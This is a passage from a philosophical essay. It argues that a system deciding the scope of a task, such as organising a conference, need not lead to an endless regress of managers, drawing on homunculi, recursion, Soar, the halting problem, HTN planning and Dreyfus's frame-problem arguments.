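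The psychologist Fred Attneave had already stated the general principle in his 1961 paper *In Defense of Homunculi*. Nizami (2017), in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, quotes its main claim, that a regress arises "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything". Attneave thought there could be homunculi inside homunculi, provided that each had some functions the next smaller one lacked. Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) turned this into a description of how AI researchers work. They divide a task, such as understanding a sentence, among a committee of homunculi, then divide each member's job among a committee of less clever ones. They continue until the members only have to add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, at which point a machine can replace them. The philosopher William Lycan, in *Consciousness* (1987), added that there are many levels between a person and a nerve cell, and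 that the same component may look like a worker from below and a mechanism from above.

### Adding with parts that cannot add

A clerk who added eight-digit numbers from memory alone would have to know the answers to 10⁸ × 10⁸ = 10¹⁶ sums. Eight clerks can instead add one column each. To add 47,382,916 and 25,840,377, each clerk receives two digits and any carry from the neighbour on the right, writes down the last digit of the total, and passes any carry to the left. The clerk on the far right adds 6 and 7, writes 3 and carries 1. The next adds 1, 7 and the carried 1, writes 9 and carries nothing. When the last clerk has finished, the row reads 73,223,293. Each clerk needs to know only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 answers and does not need to know how long the numbers are.

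Simple circuits can replace the clerks. A *logic gate* turns one or two on-off signals into another such signal. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if exactly one is. In binary notation, which has only the digits 0 and 1, let *a* and *b* be the digits in a column and *c* the carry from the right. Then

digit = (a XOR b) XOR c

carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

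Both lines can share the result of a XOR b, so adding one column takes five gates, and adding two eight-digit binary numbers takes forty. A decimal column needs a few dozen gates because each decimal digit takes four binary digits.

No single gate in this circuit can add. Given 1 and 1, an XOR gate outputs 0 and an AND gate outputs 1, and neither is the answer to 1 + 1. Written side by side, with the AND gate's output on the left, the two outputs make 10, which is two in binary. The circuit also has no manager, because wires take each carry to the next column and no component has to decide where it goes.

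Dennett claims in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* that this is how AI broke the regress of inner agents who consult and understand inner representations. He concedes that computer science in general may deserve the credit. That seems right, since ordinary adding machines already illustrate the principle.

### When the series has to end

Simpler parts end the series only under a definite condition. Let m(n) be a whole number, zero or more, that measures how much of the relevant ability the nth agent in a series needs. Suppose that

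m(0) > m(1) > m(2) > …

If ability is measured in whole numbers and falls at every step, the series has at most m(0) + 1 members, where m(0) is the ability of the first system, because whole numbers cannot keep falling without passing zero. The little man at the screen violates this condition, since he needs exactly as much vision as his host. There must also be a lowest level. If ability fell from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on, it would never reach one. Logic gates are the lowest level for addition because a gate needs no arithmetic. Programs that call themselves on smaller and smaller inputs stop for the same reason.

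The condition shows that the second premise is ambiguous when it says that the scope decision requires intelligence "of the same kind" as the task. Adding one column is the same kind of work as adding eight, but there is less of it. If the objector means "the same kind" only in this sense, the premise gives no reason for the series to continue forever. The regress needs the stronger claim that the ability required never falls to zero, however small the remaining question becomes.

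One way to apply this to the conference is to let the managers get simpler as the chain goes up, like Attneave's nested homunculi. A₀ has to organise the conference, A₁ has to decide which possible subgoals belong to that task, and A₂ has to decide which enquiries A₁ may make. A crude rule might be enough for A₂, such as "read the instructions, ask at most one colleague and stop after ten minutes". But a manager may need more ability than the system it manages, because judging how much enquiry a delicate matter deserves can be harder than dealing with the matter itself.

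The other way, closer to Dennett's committee, is to break A₁ into its parts. If A₁ consists of simple tests, none of which requires a scope decision, A₂ has nothing to do. This reply is safer because it does not depend on each manager being simpler than the one before.

### Nizami's criticism

Lance Nizami, an independent researcher, argues that Attneave and Dennett merely assume that the regress ends. He defines a homunculus as containing another of equal ability, so in his view anyone who gives it fewer duties has redefined it, not removed it. But a definition cannot show that a brain or a machine contains anything that fits it. Nizami also asks what operates the functions that a reduced homunculus no longer controls. Presumably other parts do, as the other seven clerks handle the other seven columns.

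His anatomical objection is that neurons lie beside one another, never inside one another, so homunculi made of neurons could not be nested. He compares them to an army division, whose platoons are drawn as boxes inside companies on paper but stand next to each other on the parade ground. This is true, but the boxes show how work is divided, and that doesn't depend on where the soldiers stand, just as the eight clerks can divide their work without sitting inside a larger clerk.

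Nizami further objects that even picking the larger of two numbers is something whole human beings do, so Dennett's simplest homunculi still behave like people. This proves little, because simple machines can also do some of the things people do, such as keeping time.

A more serious difficulty concerns meaning. Nizami cites the philosopher Joseph Margolis, who argued in 1980 that Dennett had no way to reduce the intentional, which includes purposes and states of knowing, to the non-intentional. However small and numerous the components are, we still treat them as intentional if we describe them as handling information or saying yes and no. McMullen makes the related argument that a "completely stupid knower" is a contradiction in terms. John Searle, whom Nizami also quotes, held that without a homunculus there is no computation, only an electronic circuit. On this view, the forty gates add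 because somebody reads their voltages as digits.

This does count against treating the adding circuit as a model of understanding. The circuit does not know that it is adding, and Ryle would probably have classed it with his well-regulated clock, which keeps good time without being intelligent. For Ryle, an intelligent person applies standards, and so is ready to notice and correct mistakes and to learn from other people's examples. Forty gates with fixed wiring do neither. But the boldest form of the regress objection is about what a finite machine can do. A machine that reliably sorted subgoals as well as a competent organiser could get a conference organised even if philosophers still disputed whether it understood conferences.

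Nizami's own proposal also helps the objector less than one might expect, because he too accepts that a whole can have an ability that none of its parts has. He thinks that discriminating, interpreting and comparing emerge from the activity of an enormous number of neurons, meaning that they are abilities of the whole that we cannot work out from the parts. He disagrees with Dennett about whether taking the whole apart would explain the ability, but that matters mainly to someone who objects that scope decisions remain unexplained.

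### Whether intelligence divides like a sum

Addition is a favourable example because each column needs only one fact about the rest of the sum, the carry. Other work is harder to divide. Eight translators who each received one word of a pun would probably lose the joke, since it depends on how the words go together. The addition example doesn't show that judging the scope of a task can be divided as easily as a sum.

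Fodor did not claim to have shown this even for tying shoelaces. He described the little man as a temporary stand-in for psychological faculties, and knew of no correct theory that specified them. It is easy to draw a diagram that divides a task among simpler parts, but one of those parts may still need all the intelligence the diagram was meant to explain. Dennett's test for this was whether the program runs. If it does, it can't contain a homunculus, because the computer had none to supply. This is a good test, but programs have to pass it separately for each ability, and most of those that could pass it in 1978 did quite narrow jobs.

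The brain is another example. A single neuron cannot organise a conference or recognise that a rail link is not part of one, but a person made of such cells can do both. The model in which the basal ganglia learn when to open a gate to memory is an attempt to explain how one small part of such control could arise without an inner agent. If the brain produces these abilities, they come from parts that lack them, even though nobody can yet specify how the work is divided among those parts in the way Fodor's foreman might have wished.

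### Scope decisions that simple tests can make

Many of the conference organiser's scope decisions would divide quite easily. Suppose the department provides a budget, a date for the conference and a list of contracts that nobody may change. The system can then put each possible subgoal through three tests:

- whether it costs more than the money that is left, which takes one comparison;
- whether it would finish after the conference opens, which takes another;
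- whether it changes a contract on the list, which the system can look up.

The rail link fails the first two. It would cost far more than a conference and take years to build, so a manager could reject it without knowing what a conference is. This casts some doubt on the second premise, which seemed plausible partly because telling the hall from the rail link appeared to require that knowledge.

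Simple tests also give wrong results. A department worried about lobbying might forbid all contact with the transport ministry, which would stop the campaign but also block an email asking whether trains will run that weekend. The department could permit questions and forbid requests, but "Could the ministry consider a later train?" is arguably both. This is Ryle's difficulty about maxims again. A gate can apply a rule without good sense, so it applies the rule even where a sensible person would make an exception. Papert's reply to Dreyfus covers such mistakes if they are no more common than a human organiser's.

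The decision about the caterer's contract is much harder if the contract is not on the list, because nobody has listed everything the department values. The caterer might be the only local firm that can cook safely for a colleague with allergies, or might have fed the department on credit in a bad year. One could divide the decision into asking who benefits from the contract, whether they would mind a change, and whether their minding should count. But the last question seems to need nearly all the judgement that the original decision did, so dividing the decision barely reduces the ability required.

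Dennett acknowledged this kind of difficulty in the same essay where he claimed the regress had been overcome. He borrowed Plato's image of a man who owns all the birds in an aviary but has to catch the right one when he needs it. People likewise have to find the right piece of what they know at the right time, and Dennett considered this a deep and unsolved problem. An organiser may know about the colleague's allergy but fail to think of it while reading the caterer's prices.

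A manager can also be made of parts that are not tests anybody could write down. An artificial neural network multiplies, adds and compares numbers, using values it acquired in training, and no single multiplication is about caterers. If such a network judged the contract as well as a person would, then parts that don't understand scope would together have made a hard decision about scope. The network's builders might be unable to explain how, but that would support only the objection about explanation.

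The second premise is therefore false as a general claim, though it may well be true of decisions like the one about the caterer, where the manager needs roughly the intelligence of a good organiser. But a good organiser already has that intelligence. Fodor used a version of Ryle's regress to argue that speaking Latin well is not a separate activity from speaking Latin. If speaking Latin well needed separate instructions, following those instructions well would need further instructions, and so on. Organising a conference within its proper limits may likewise be one activity. If so, a hard scope decision requires a capable organiser, but not a second one to manage the first.

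## Whether each subproblem needs a separate system

Suppose the decision about the caterer's contract does take all the judgement of a good organiser. According to the third premise, the organiser must then hand this decision to an AI system that has not yet appeared in the chain. Programmers have been writing counterexamples since the 1950s using *recursion*, a technique in which a program solves part of its problem by starting another run of itself. The program is a fixed list of instructions, and each run, or *call*, is one occasion on which a computer carries them out. A single program can have many calls, just as a cook can make many dinners from one recipe.

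### The Tower of Hanoi

The standard example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three rods and a stack of discs of different sizes. The discs start on one rod, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another rod, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on top of a smaller one. The following procedure moves *n* discs from one rod to a target rod, using the third rod as a spare:

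1. If *n* = 1, move the disc to the target rod and stop.
2. Otherwise, use this procedure to move the top *n* − 1 discs to the spare rod.
3. Move the one disc that remains to the target rod.
4. Use this procedure to move the *n* − 1 discs from the spare rod to the target rod.

With three discs on rod A and rod C as the target, the calls and moves are as follows:

- Call for three discs, A to C
  - Call for two discs, A to B
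    - Call for one disc: the small disc goes from A to C (move 1)
    - The medium disc goes from A to B (move 2)
    - Call for one disc: the small disc goes from C to B (move 3)
  - The large disc goes from A to C (move 4)
  - Call for two discs, B to C
    - Call for one disc: the small disc goes from B to A (move 5)
    - The medium disc goes from B to C (move 6)
    - Call for one disc: the small disc goes from A to C (move 7)

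There are seven moves and three levels of calls. If M(n) is the number of moves for *n* discs, then

M(1) = 1 and M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

No method needs fewer moves, because the largest disc cannot reach the target rod until all the others are on the spare rod, and the others must then be moved on top of it. The total grows so quickly that sixty-four discs take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, or some 585 billion years at one move a second.

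Memory use grows much more slowly. The call for three discs cannot finish until the calls it started have finished, so the computer has to record which rods that call was using and where to resume it. It keeps these records in a *stack*, adding each new one on top and removing it when the call ends. By the time the second call for two discs begins, the first has ended and its space is free. The stack never holds more than three records here, or more than 64 with 64 discs, and the number of programs stays the same.

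The procedure also provably stops. It has a *base case*, a subproblem that it solves without dividing it further. Here the base case is a single disc, and a call for one disc ends after one move. A call for *n* discs consists of two calls for *n* − 1 discs and one move, so it ends if calls for *n* − 1 discs end. Calls for two discs therefore end, as do calls for three, and so on for any number. The proof needs both the base case and a quantity that shrinks towards it at every call. Without step 1, the procedure would go on to call itself for zero discs, then minus one, until the computer ran out of memory.

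Dennett's series of committees ended because the members became simpler at each level. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi instead uses the same procedure at every level but applies it to fewer discs each time, from sixty-four down to one. A series of subproblems can therefore end even if, as the second premise requires, every level uses the same ability.

An objector might count each call, rather than each program, as a "further system". The third premise would then be true of the puzzle, but there would be only seven systems. The series would be endless only if every call started another, and a call for one disc does not.

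A fairer complaint is that the puzzle is too easy, because the programmer has already decided how to divide it and the rules define what belongs to the task. The trace is a tree of subproblems, but a finite tree does not guarantee a finite chain of managers. A program that has to choose its own subgoals would be a better test.

### Choosing subgoals by comparing states

In 1957, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote such a program, the General Problem Solver. Its method, *means–ends analysis*, compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action is not yet possible, the program makes enabling it a subgoal and applies the same method to that.

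With three discs on rod A, the most serious difference from the goal is that the large disc is not on C. It cannot move there yet because two discs are on top of it, so the program sets a subgoal of moving the medium disc to B. The small disc blocks that move, so the program sets a further subgoal of moving the small disc to C, which it can do immediately. This is the first move in the trace above, although the program has no instruction to begin by moving *n* − 1 discs.

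The program picks subgoals through the comparison, so it needs no separate system for this, and it can repeat the comparison at any level. However, its users had to specify the possible actions, the kinds of difference, and which actions reduce which differences. It solved well-defined puzzles, but on larger problems the number of combinations soon became too great.

The method also tests only whether a subgoal helps. If a conference-organising program built this way found that too few people could reach the town, it would start lobbying the transport ministry for a rail link, provided that lobbying was on its list of actions. Otherwise, it would never consider the rail link. Either way, whoever wrote the list has decided the program's scope. The General Problem Solver therefore shows that one program can find its own subgoals, but not that it can decide which of them it ought to pursue.

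### Soar and the choice between choices

Newell later helped to design a program that can treat any of its own choices as a problem to solve. *Soar* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1986) describes it as an architecture for general intelligence, meaning a set of memories and processes that stays the same for every task. Programmers add knowledge about particular tasks as if–then rules. Some rules propose *operators*, which are possible actions or steps of reasoning. Others express preferences, for instance that one operator is better than another. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to select an operator.

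When the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar reaches an *impasse* and creates a *substate*, a separate workspace whose goal is to resolve the impasse. The 1986 paper uses the example of the eight puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board with one gap. If three tiles could move into the gap and no rule favours any of them, choosing between them becomes a subgoal. Working out how to carry out a move or judging its result can also become a subgoal.

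Inside the substate, Soar proposes and selects operators as before. If it gets stuck there too, it creates another substate below the first. This is close to the objection's chain of managers. Suppose a conference organiser written in Soar has two operators, one to renegotiate the caterer's contract and one to leave it alone, and no rule for choosing between them. In the first substate, which corresponds to A₁, it could read the department's old correspondence or ask the head of department. If no rule settles that choice, it has to choose a source in a second substate, which corresponds to A₂. A rule might apply there at once, such as "prefer the source that takes less time". The organiser then reads the correspondence, learns that the department values the caterer, and leaves the contract alone.

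All three levels belong to the same program and draw on the same store of rules. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, contrasts this with MIDCA and Clarion, two architectures that have separate modules for reasoning about reasoning. A designer can therefore choose whether to include a separate manager. This is strong evidence against the third premise, that every system must have one.

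The descent need not end. *NL2GenSym* (2025), a paper on using language models to write rules for Soar, notes that substates can in theory nest indefinitely. The paper presents this as a strength, but it is also a danger. If no rule applies in a substate, Soar has no operator to select there, which is itself an impasse, and the next substate has the same problem. A Soar program without relevant knowledge would therefore keep creating substates until something stopped it, which is the regress the objection describes. The Soar manual states that the architecture cannot solve any problem until somebody adds knowledge to it.

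Knowledge is also the main thing that stops Soar from creating further substates. As soon as the rules at some level favour one operator, Soar selects it without creating a substate, so an immediate preference ends the recursion as a single disc does in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules can also declare the remaining options equally good, in which case Soar may pick one at random. This is sensible if, for example, the organiser has no reason to prefer one of two suitable halls. Laird adds that a program can monitor how long it has spent in a substate and settle for a less than ideal choice, or even a random one, when time is short.

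Soar can also abandon several substates at once. It works through the stack from the oldest state to the newest, and if a decision becomes possible at a higher level, Soar removes everything below it. In the manual's example, a program is considering whether to move block A or block B when a child throws block A out of the window. Similarly, if the caterer went out of business, the organiser could drop its unfinished enquiries about the contract.

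### Keeping the answer

When a substate produces an answer, Soar can store it as a new rule, a process called *chunking*. It traces back through the reasoning to find which facts outside the substate the answer depended on. Those facts become the "if" part of the rule, and the answer becomes the "then" part. Soar also replaces particular objects with variables where it can, so the rule applies to similar cases.

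The organiser might acquire the rule "if the department values a contract, prefer to leave it alone". The next time it faced such a choice, perhaps about the printer's contract, the rule would apply at once. The program would need no substate for a decision that once took two levels of management. This is somewhat like a human organiser who can work without a colleague once she has trained him, except that the program has trained itself.

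According to Laird, chunking works only when the decisions in a substate are deterministic, so that the same facts always lead to the same result, and Soar does not use it for decisions that depend on numerical preferences. Soar also learns nothing when an outside event removes the impasse, as when the child throws the block. Laird describes a recent redesign that makes new rules correct relative to the reasoning in the substate, but if that reasoning was mistaken, Soar will store the mistake and repeat it more quickly.

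Every level of Soar uses the same rules, so a bad rule can spoil both a decision and the substate that is supposed to improve it. This matters for the version of the objection about final checks, because a separate reviewer with different knowledge might notice the error. In some cases that is a good reason to have a second system, but it is a reason about reliability. It doesn't support the third premise, which claims that the first system could not decide at all.

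Soar was also a long way from human-level AI in 1986. Laird and colleagues had run it on many puzzles and on part of R1, a large program that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Their version covered about a quarter of what R1 did. They listed the automatic acquisition of new tasks among the major abilities still missing, so people had to set up each task for Soar, which settled much of the task's scope. Soar is a counterexample to the claim that a system needs a separate system to manage its choices, but it doesn't show how much knowledge a system would need to manage them as well as a person does. The same question arises for newer language-model agents, which can start copies of themselves.

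### Programs that never stop

The critic is right that a program that calls itself can run for ever. The Tower of Hanoi procedure avoids this because the number of discs falls at every call. Another procedure starts with a positive whole number and stops if the number is 1. If the number is even, the procedure calls itself on half of it, and if the number is odd, on three times the number plus one. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. This procedure has a base case, but the number does not shrink at every call, so the proof that the Tower of Hanoi procedure stops does not apply. For decades, mathematicians could not prove whether it stops for every starting number.

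One might hope for a general method of telling in advance which programs will stop. This is the *halting problem*, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed that no program can solve it for all programs and all inputs. Suppose there were a program H that could. Given any program P and any input, H would always stop and report correctly whether P stops on that input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program P, uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text, and does the opposite:

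D runs for ever on P if H reports that P stops on its own text.

D stops on P if H reports that P does not stop on its own text.

When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H reports that it stops, and stops if H reports that it runs for ever. H's report is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right, so there is no such program as H.

The proof doesn't rule out knowing whether a particular program stops. We can prove that the Hanoi procedure does, for example. Turing's result is also about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so without new input it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself for ever. In principle, we could wait to see which happens, but even a small machine has far too many states for anyone to wait that long.

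### Planning by dividing tasks

A similar limit applies to programs that plan by dividing tasks into subtasks. In *hierarchical task network planning*, a user gives the planner a set of tasks and constraints on them, such as their order. *Primitive* tasks are actions the planner can schedule directly. *Compound* tasks must be divided, so the user also supplies *methods*, each of which replaces a compound task with smaller ones. The planner replaces compound tasks until only primitive ones are left, then looks for an order that satisfies all the constraints.

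Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) proved in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. The problem is only *semi-decidable*, meaning that a program can be guaranteed to find a plan if there is one, but may search forever if there is none. This holds even if no method produces more than two subtasks.

A plan for a compound task may have to revisit states any number of times, so even in a world with finitely many states, there may be no maximum plan length at which the planner can stop searching. In older forms of planning, the aim is only to reach a certain state, so a plan never has to pass through the same state twice and there are finitely many plans to check. A compound task can require going back. For example, a round trip to New York ends where it began, so a planner that checked only the final state would accept staying at home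 as a solution.

The proof uses the fact that a method replaces a task with subtasks much as a *context-free grammar* replaces one symbol with others to build a string. Erol and colleagues encode two grammars in a single planning problem, with constraints that make them alternate and make the second match each symbol the first produces. A plan then exists exactly when both grammars can produce the same string, and computer scientists already knew that no program can decide this for every pair of grammars.

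Certain restrictions make the problem decidable, so that a program can always stop with the right answer. One is to give every task a level from 0 to some number *k* and allow methods to replace a task only with lower-level tasks. No task can then be divided more than *k* times in succession, for the same reason that the Hanoi procedure stops. Erol and colleagues find examples in manufacturing, where workers make the components before they assemble the product. Much of the planning for a conference probably has this structure too, since arranging food leads to agreeing a menu, which leads to sending emails, but sending an email does not lead back to arranging food.

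Another restriction is to put all the tasks in a fixed order, so that the subtasks of one cannot mix with those of another. The problem is then decidable, because the planner can fill in a table showing which final states each task can lead to from each starting state. But the problem can still be far too large to solve by a general method. With a hundred yes-or-no facts about the world, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and about 10⁶⁰ pairs of starting and final states.

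*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* proves that a third way to make the problem decidable is to let the planner insert tasks that no method calls for. But this may weaken the user's control over scope. In an example from Erol and colleagues, a planner has to get someone to New York and considers driving, although the traveller has no licence. Driving lessons would help, but the user may regard them as an unacceptable solution and can write the driving method so that it applies only to people who already have a licence. A planner free to insert any task might add the lessons anyway. The lessons play the same role here as the rail link does in the conference example, and in ordinary hierarchical planning a person again rules them out.

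### What the limits rule out

These results partly support the critic. Nobody can write a planner that takes any collection of tasks and methods and always stops with either a plan or a correct statement that none exists. Nor can anyone write a program that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will finish. If human-level AI required such guarantees, it would be impossible.

People cannot solve every problem either. No human organiser can determine, for every pair of grammars, whether they share a string, but people can still organise conferences. A proof that every method fails on some problem does not establish that organising a conference is one of those problems. Demanding that machines succeed on all problems would repeat the mistake Papert found in Dreyfus, of holding machines to a standard that no person meets. Someone who thinks people can solve problems that no program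 can would need a separate argument, such as Penrose's.

The tasks people do also have limits that the general problem lacks. A conference has an opening date, so a plan with infinitely many steps, or even a billion, is useless. Suppose the organiser has 30 kinds of action and can take at most 1,000 of them before the date. The number of possible plans is then finite, and whether one of them works is decidable. But there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ plans of full length, far too many to check. In practice the difficulty is the size of the search, not undecidability, and human organisers cope by considering very few of the possible plans.

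### Depth limits and deadlines

A programmer can make any search stop by limiting it. A *depth limit* caps the number of nested calls, and a time limit ends the search after a set time. The search then loses *completeness*, the property of always finding a solution if there is one. In *UMCP*, Erol, Hendler and Nau present a planning procedure and prove that it is complete, but their other result implies that it must run for ever on some problems. With a limit, it would always stop but would sometimes miss a plan. Similarly, if the computer allows only three levels of calls, the Hanoi procedure can move three discs but not four, although the four-disc puzzle has a solution in fifteen moves.

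A program can recover some of the loss by searching to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3, and so on, which programmers call *iterative deepening*. This will reach any solution at a finite depth, but it repeats earlier work. If there is no solution, the program may keep deepening forever, so it still needs a deadline to guarantee an answer.

A program with a deadline should also distinguish between proving that there is no plan and failing to find one in time. If the conference organiser has spent two hours on the caterer's contract without deciding, it can leave the contract as it is and tell the department that the matter is still open. The programmer can write the two-hour limit into the program, so no other manager is needed to set it. The limit may be too long or too short, and when it is rational to stop is a separate question.

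When the deadline arrives, the program can choose only among the possibilities it has considered. If none of the organiser's rules retrieves the colleague's allergy when it compares caterers, more time and more substates may not help, because the comparison will still omit the fact that should decide it.

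## Whether relevance must be decided before it can be recognised

An organiser seems to need to know already what matters in order to think of the colleague's allergy at the right moment. The first premise similarly requires a system to sort its subgoals *before* starting work. If every decision about what matters depends on an earlier one, no system can begin.

AI researchers know a version of this difficulty as the *frame problem*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named it in 1969 while trying to describe the effects of actions in logic. The statement that somebody has moved a lectern into the hall does not imply that the hall still has two hundred seats, so a program needs a way to infer what an action leaves unchanged without a separate statement for every fact. Logicians have since found workable methods for this. Philosophers use the name more broadly, for the problem of finding what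 is relevant to a decision among everything one knows.

Dennett illustrated the broader problem in 1984 with a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. A second robot works out the consequences of its plans, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it blows up while listing the thousands it has decided to ignore. This last robot follows something very like the first premise. The story is a good warning against that design, but it doesn't show that every design must work this way.

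### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, turned the difficulty into two regresses. One is aimed at psychologists who believe that all intelligent behaviour comes from following rules, often unconsciously. A rule such as "protect contracts that the department values" has no effect until somebody recognises a case to which it applies. If recognising the case takes another rule, applying that rule takes a further one, much as in Ryle's regress of maxims. Dreyfus argues that pointing to plain facts doesn't end the series, because on this theory people recognise even plain facts by rule. He quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who had acknowledged the criticism that a set of rules seems to need a person or agent to interpret it.

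The series might end in physical inputs, such as the light and sound that reach the senses. A system could turn these into numbers and process them by rule without interpreting anything. Dreyfus attributes this view to Fodor and grants that it makes sense. He objects that nobody had found the enormously complicated rules it would require, and that the brain seemed to him to work more like an analogue computer, which operates on continuous quantities.

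Perhaps the lowest rules apply automatically, with no instructions for applying them. Dreyfus replies that anyone who allows this at the lowest level has no reason to insist on unconscious rules at the higher ones. He also asks what the lowest rules would apply to, if not to physical energy or to ordinary objects such as knives. Some psychologists proposed "stimulus information" as something between the two, but in his view none of them had defined it.

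These are reasonable doubts about a theory of people, but they give little support to an objection to machines. A computer's lowest rules do apply automatically, since an AND gate needs no further rule to detect that both inputs are 1. Dreyfus accepts this. In his history of computing he describes a machine with rules built into its circuits, which needs no human judgement once it has its program. He also allows that AI researchers, unlike psychologists, can easily identify their basic data as digitised sound waves and the dots of a television picture. His case against machines therefore depends on the other regress.

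### The knife and its contexts

A dot in a television picture means nothing by itself. To find a knife, a program has to group the dots, and the same dots can be grouped in several ways. The right grouping depends on the context, but a computer can recognise the context only by applying rules to more dots.

Dreyfus gives the example of a knife, whose relevance and meaning depend on whether the setting is domestic, medical or a fight. In a home, a knife usually suggests that people are going to eat, which helps a program interpret what they say. But the program first has to recognise that the setting is a home. Suppose it uses white coats to identify hospitals. Cooks wear white coats too, so the coat is a good sign only if the program has already ruled out a restaurant. To do that, it needs other signs, whose value depends on a still broader context. Each context therefore requires a broader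 one, just as each manager in the objection requires another manager. The conference organiser has the same problem, because whether the caterer's price matters depends on whether this is an occasion for saving money or for keeping a promise.

One way to stop the regress would be to find signs that mean the same in every context. Dreyfus thinks some animals have them. His example is the red spot on a stickleback, which he says always signals to a male that it is time to mate. He doubts that any word or object has such a fixed meaning for people. The example helps his case more than he realised, because even this signal's meaning depends on which fish sees it. The male stickleback is the one that turns red, and the colour attracts females but provokes other males to attack.

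Alternatively, the programmer could write out a hierarchy of contexts, using a person's general sense of what usually matters. But Dreyfus argues that in some situations any fact may become important. To make the program as flexible as a person, the programmer would have to spell out everything that people take for granted. Doing so would mean looking at human life from outside, and the programmer would then be left with the same mass of meaningless facts as the computer.

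Dreyfus leaves open the possibility that a computer might start like a child and learn. He says children must begin with some fixed responses, or they could never start learning, though they later outgrow or override them. Psychology and computing were not advanced enough at the time to settle whether a machine could do the same. Dreyfus was doubtful, because the psychologist Jean Piaget's work suggested to him that learning takes the same abilities as mature intelligence. But he says he has argued only against programming a computer with ready-made adult intelligence.

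His own account of people suggests a further way out. In his view, people never start from meaningless dots. They are always already in some situation, which they carry over from the immediate past and update as things happen. A cook who picks up a knife doesn't have to infer that she is in a kitchen, since she walked into it a minute ago. Let C₀ be the situation at the start, Cₜ the situation at moment *t*, and eₜ what happens at that moment. Then

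Cₜ = f(Cₜ₋₁, eₜ)

where f is whatever process does the updating. To interpret what is happening now, the system needs an *earlier* situation but not a broader one, and the series goes back through finitely many moments to C₀. For a child, C₀ might consist of those fixed responses. For the conference organiser, it might be that the department has just sent a request. A computer can store a situation and update it too. Dreyfus would reply that people update theirs by means of needs and bodies that computers lack. That may make a great difference to how well a machine does it, but it does not bring back the regress.

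### Circles that have solutions

Papert had already answered an earlier form of the argument. In 1965 Dreyfus had described a circle: the meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context consists of other words, so every word would need a definite meaning before any word could have one. By the same reasoning, Papert replied, nobody could solve the equations

x + y = 101

x − y = 99

because we need y to find x and x to find y. Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, and neither number had to come first. Until then, x is perfectly definite as a symbol and indefinite as a number. Papert thought that Dreyfus had run these two things together when he claimed that computers can work only on "completely determinate data".

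Programs that handled such circles already existed. An assembler translates a programmer's instructions into machine code, and an instruction may be to jump to a label that the assembler hasn't reached yet. So it goes through the text once to find the labels and again to fill in their addresses. Papert also describes a program by Adolfo Guzman that found separate objects in line drawings. It used places where one edge ends against another, like the upright of a T. You can't tell from a single T which of the three regions around it belong to the foreground, but the program combined many of these ambiguous clues to interpret the whole scene.

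We can treat the knife in a similar way. Suppose a kitchen, a hospital and a fight are equally likely before a program detects a knife, a white coat and some onions. The table gives invented probabilities of detecting each object in each setting.

| | Kitchen | Hospital | Fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| White coat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Onions | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 |

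If the three things occur independently within each setting, the probability of a kitchen is 0.27 ÷ 0.2725, or about 99 per cent. The program did not have to know beforehand which signs were relevant. Now suppose it also sees a clock, and that clocks are equally common in all three settings. Each product shrinks by the same factor, so the probability of a kitchen stays the same. The clock's irrelevance is a result of the calculation, and nobody had to exclude the clock beforehand.

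The calculation does need the numbers, though, and there is no neutral way to choose them. Dreyfus reports an argument by the pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe that any two objects have equally many properties in common. If every possible grouping of a kitchen knife, a scalpel, a fork and an onion counts as a property, there are 2⁴ = 16 properties, and any two of the objects share exactly four. By this count, the knife is as similar to the onion as it is to the scalpel. Anyone who disagrees has to treat some properties as more important than others. So a system must have *some* weighting before it can recognise what is relevant, which is a point in Dreyfus's favour. But the system need not have decided on that weighting, because it may have acquired it through evolution, training or design.

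Circular dependencies can also have several solutions or none. The equations x + y = 101 and 2x + 2y = 202 leave x undetermined, and the Necker cube has two equally good interpretations. Papert conceded that resolving ambiguity was a serious practical problem and that mathematicians knew little about calculations with many interdependent variables.

He was answering papers from 1965 and 1967, so he was not responding to the regress of contexts. His reply still works against it if narrow signs can help to settle the broad context, as the onions do here. Dreyfus seems to agree that they can, at least for people, since he writes that facts "reciprocally define the situation we are in". The series would be endless only if settling each context always required a broader one and narrower signs never helped.

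### A mind made of specialists

Fodor found a regress of the same type in *massive modularity*, the theory that the mind consists entirely or mostly of *modules*, specialised mechanisms that each deal with one kind of problem. He came to regard *informational encapsulation* as their essential feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* defines a system as encapsulated to the extent that it cannot access information stored elsewhere while processing its inputs. For example, two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. Encapsulation would make the frame problem much easier, because a module with a small store of information has little to search.

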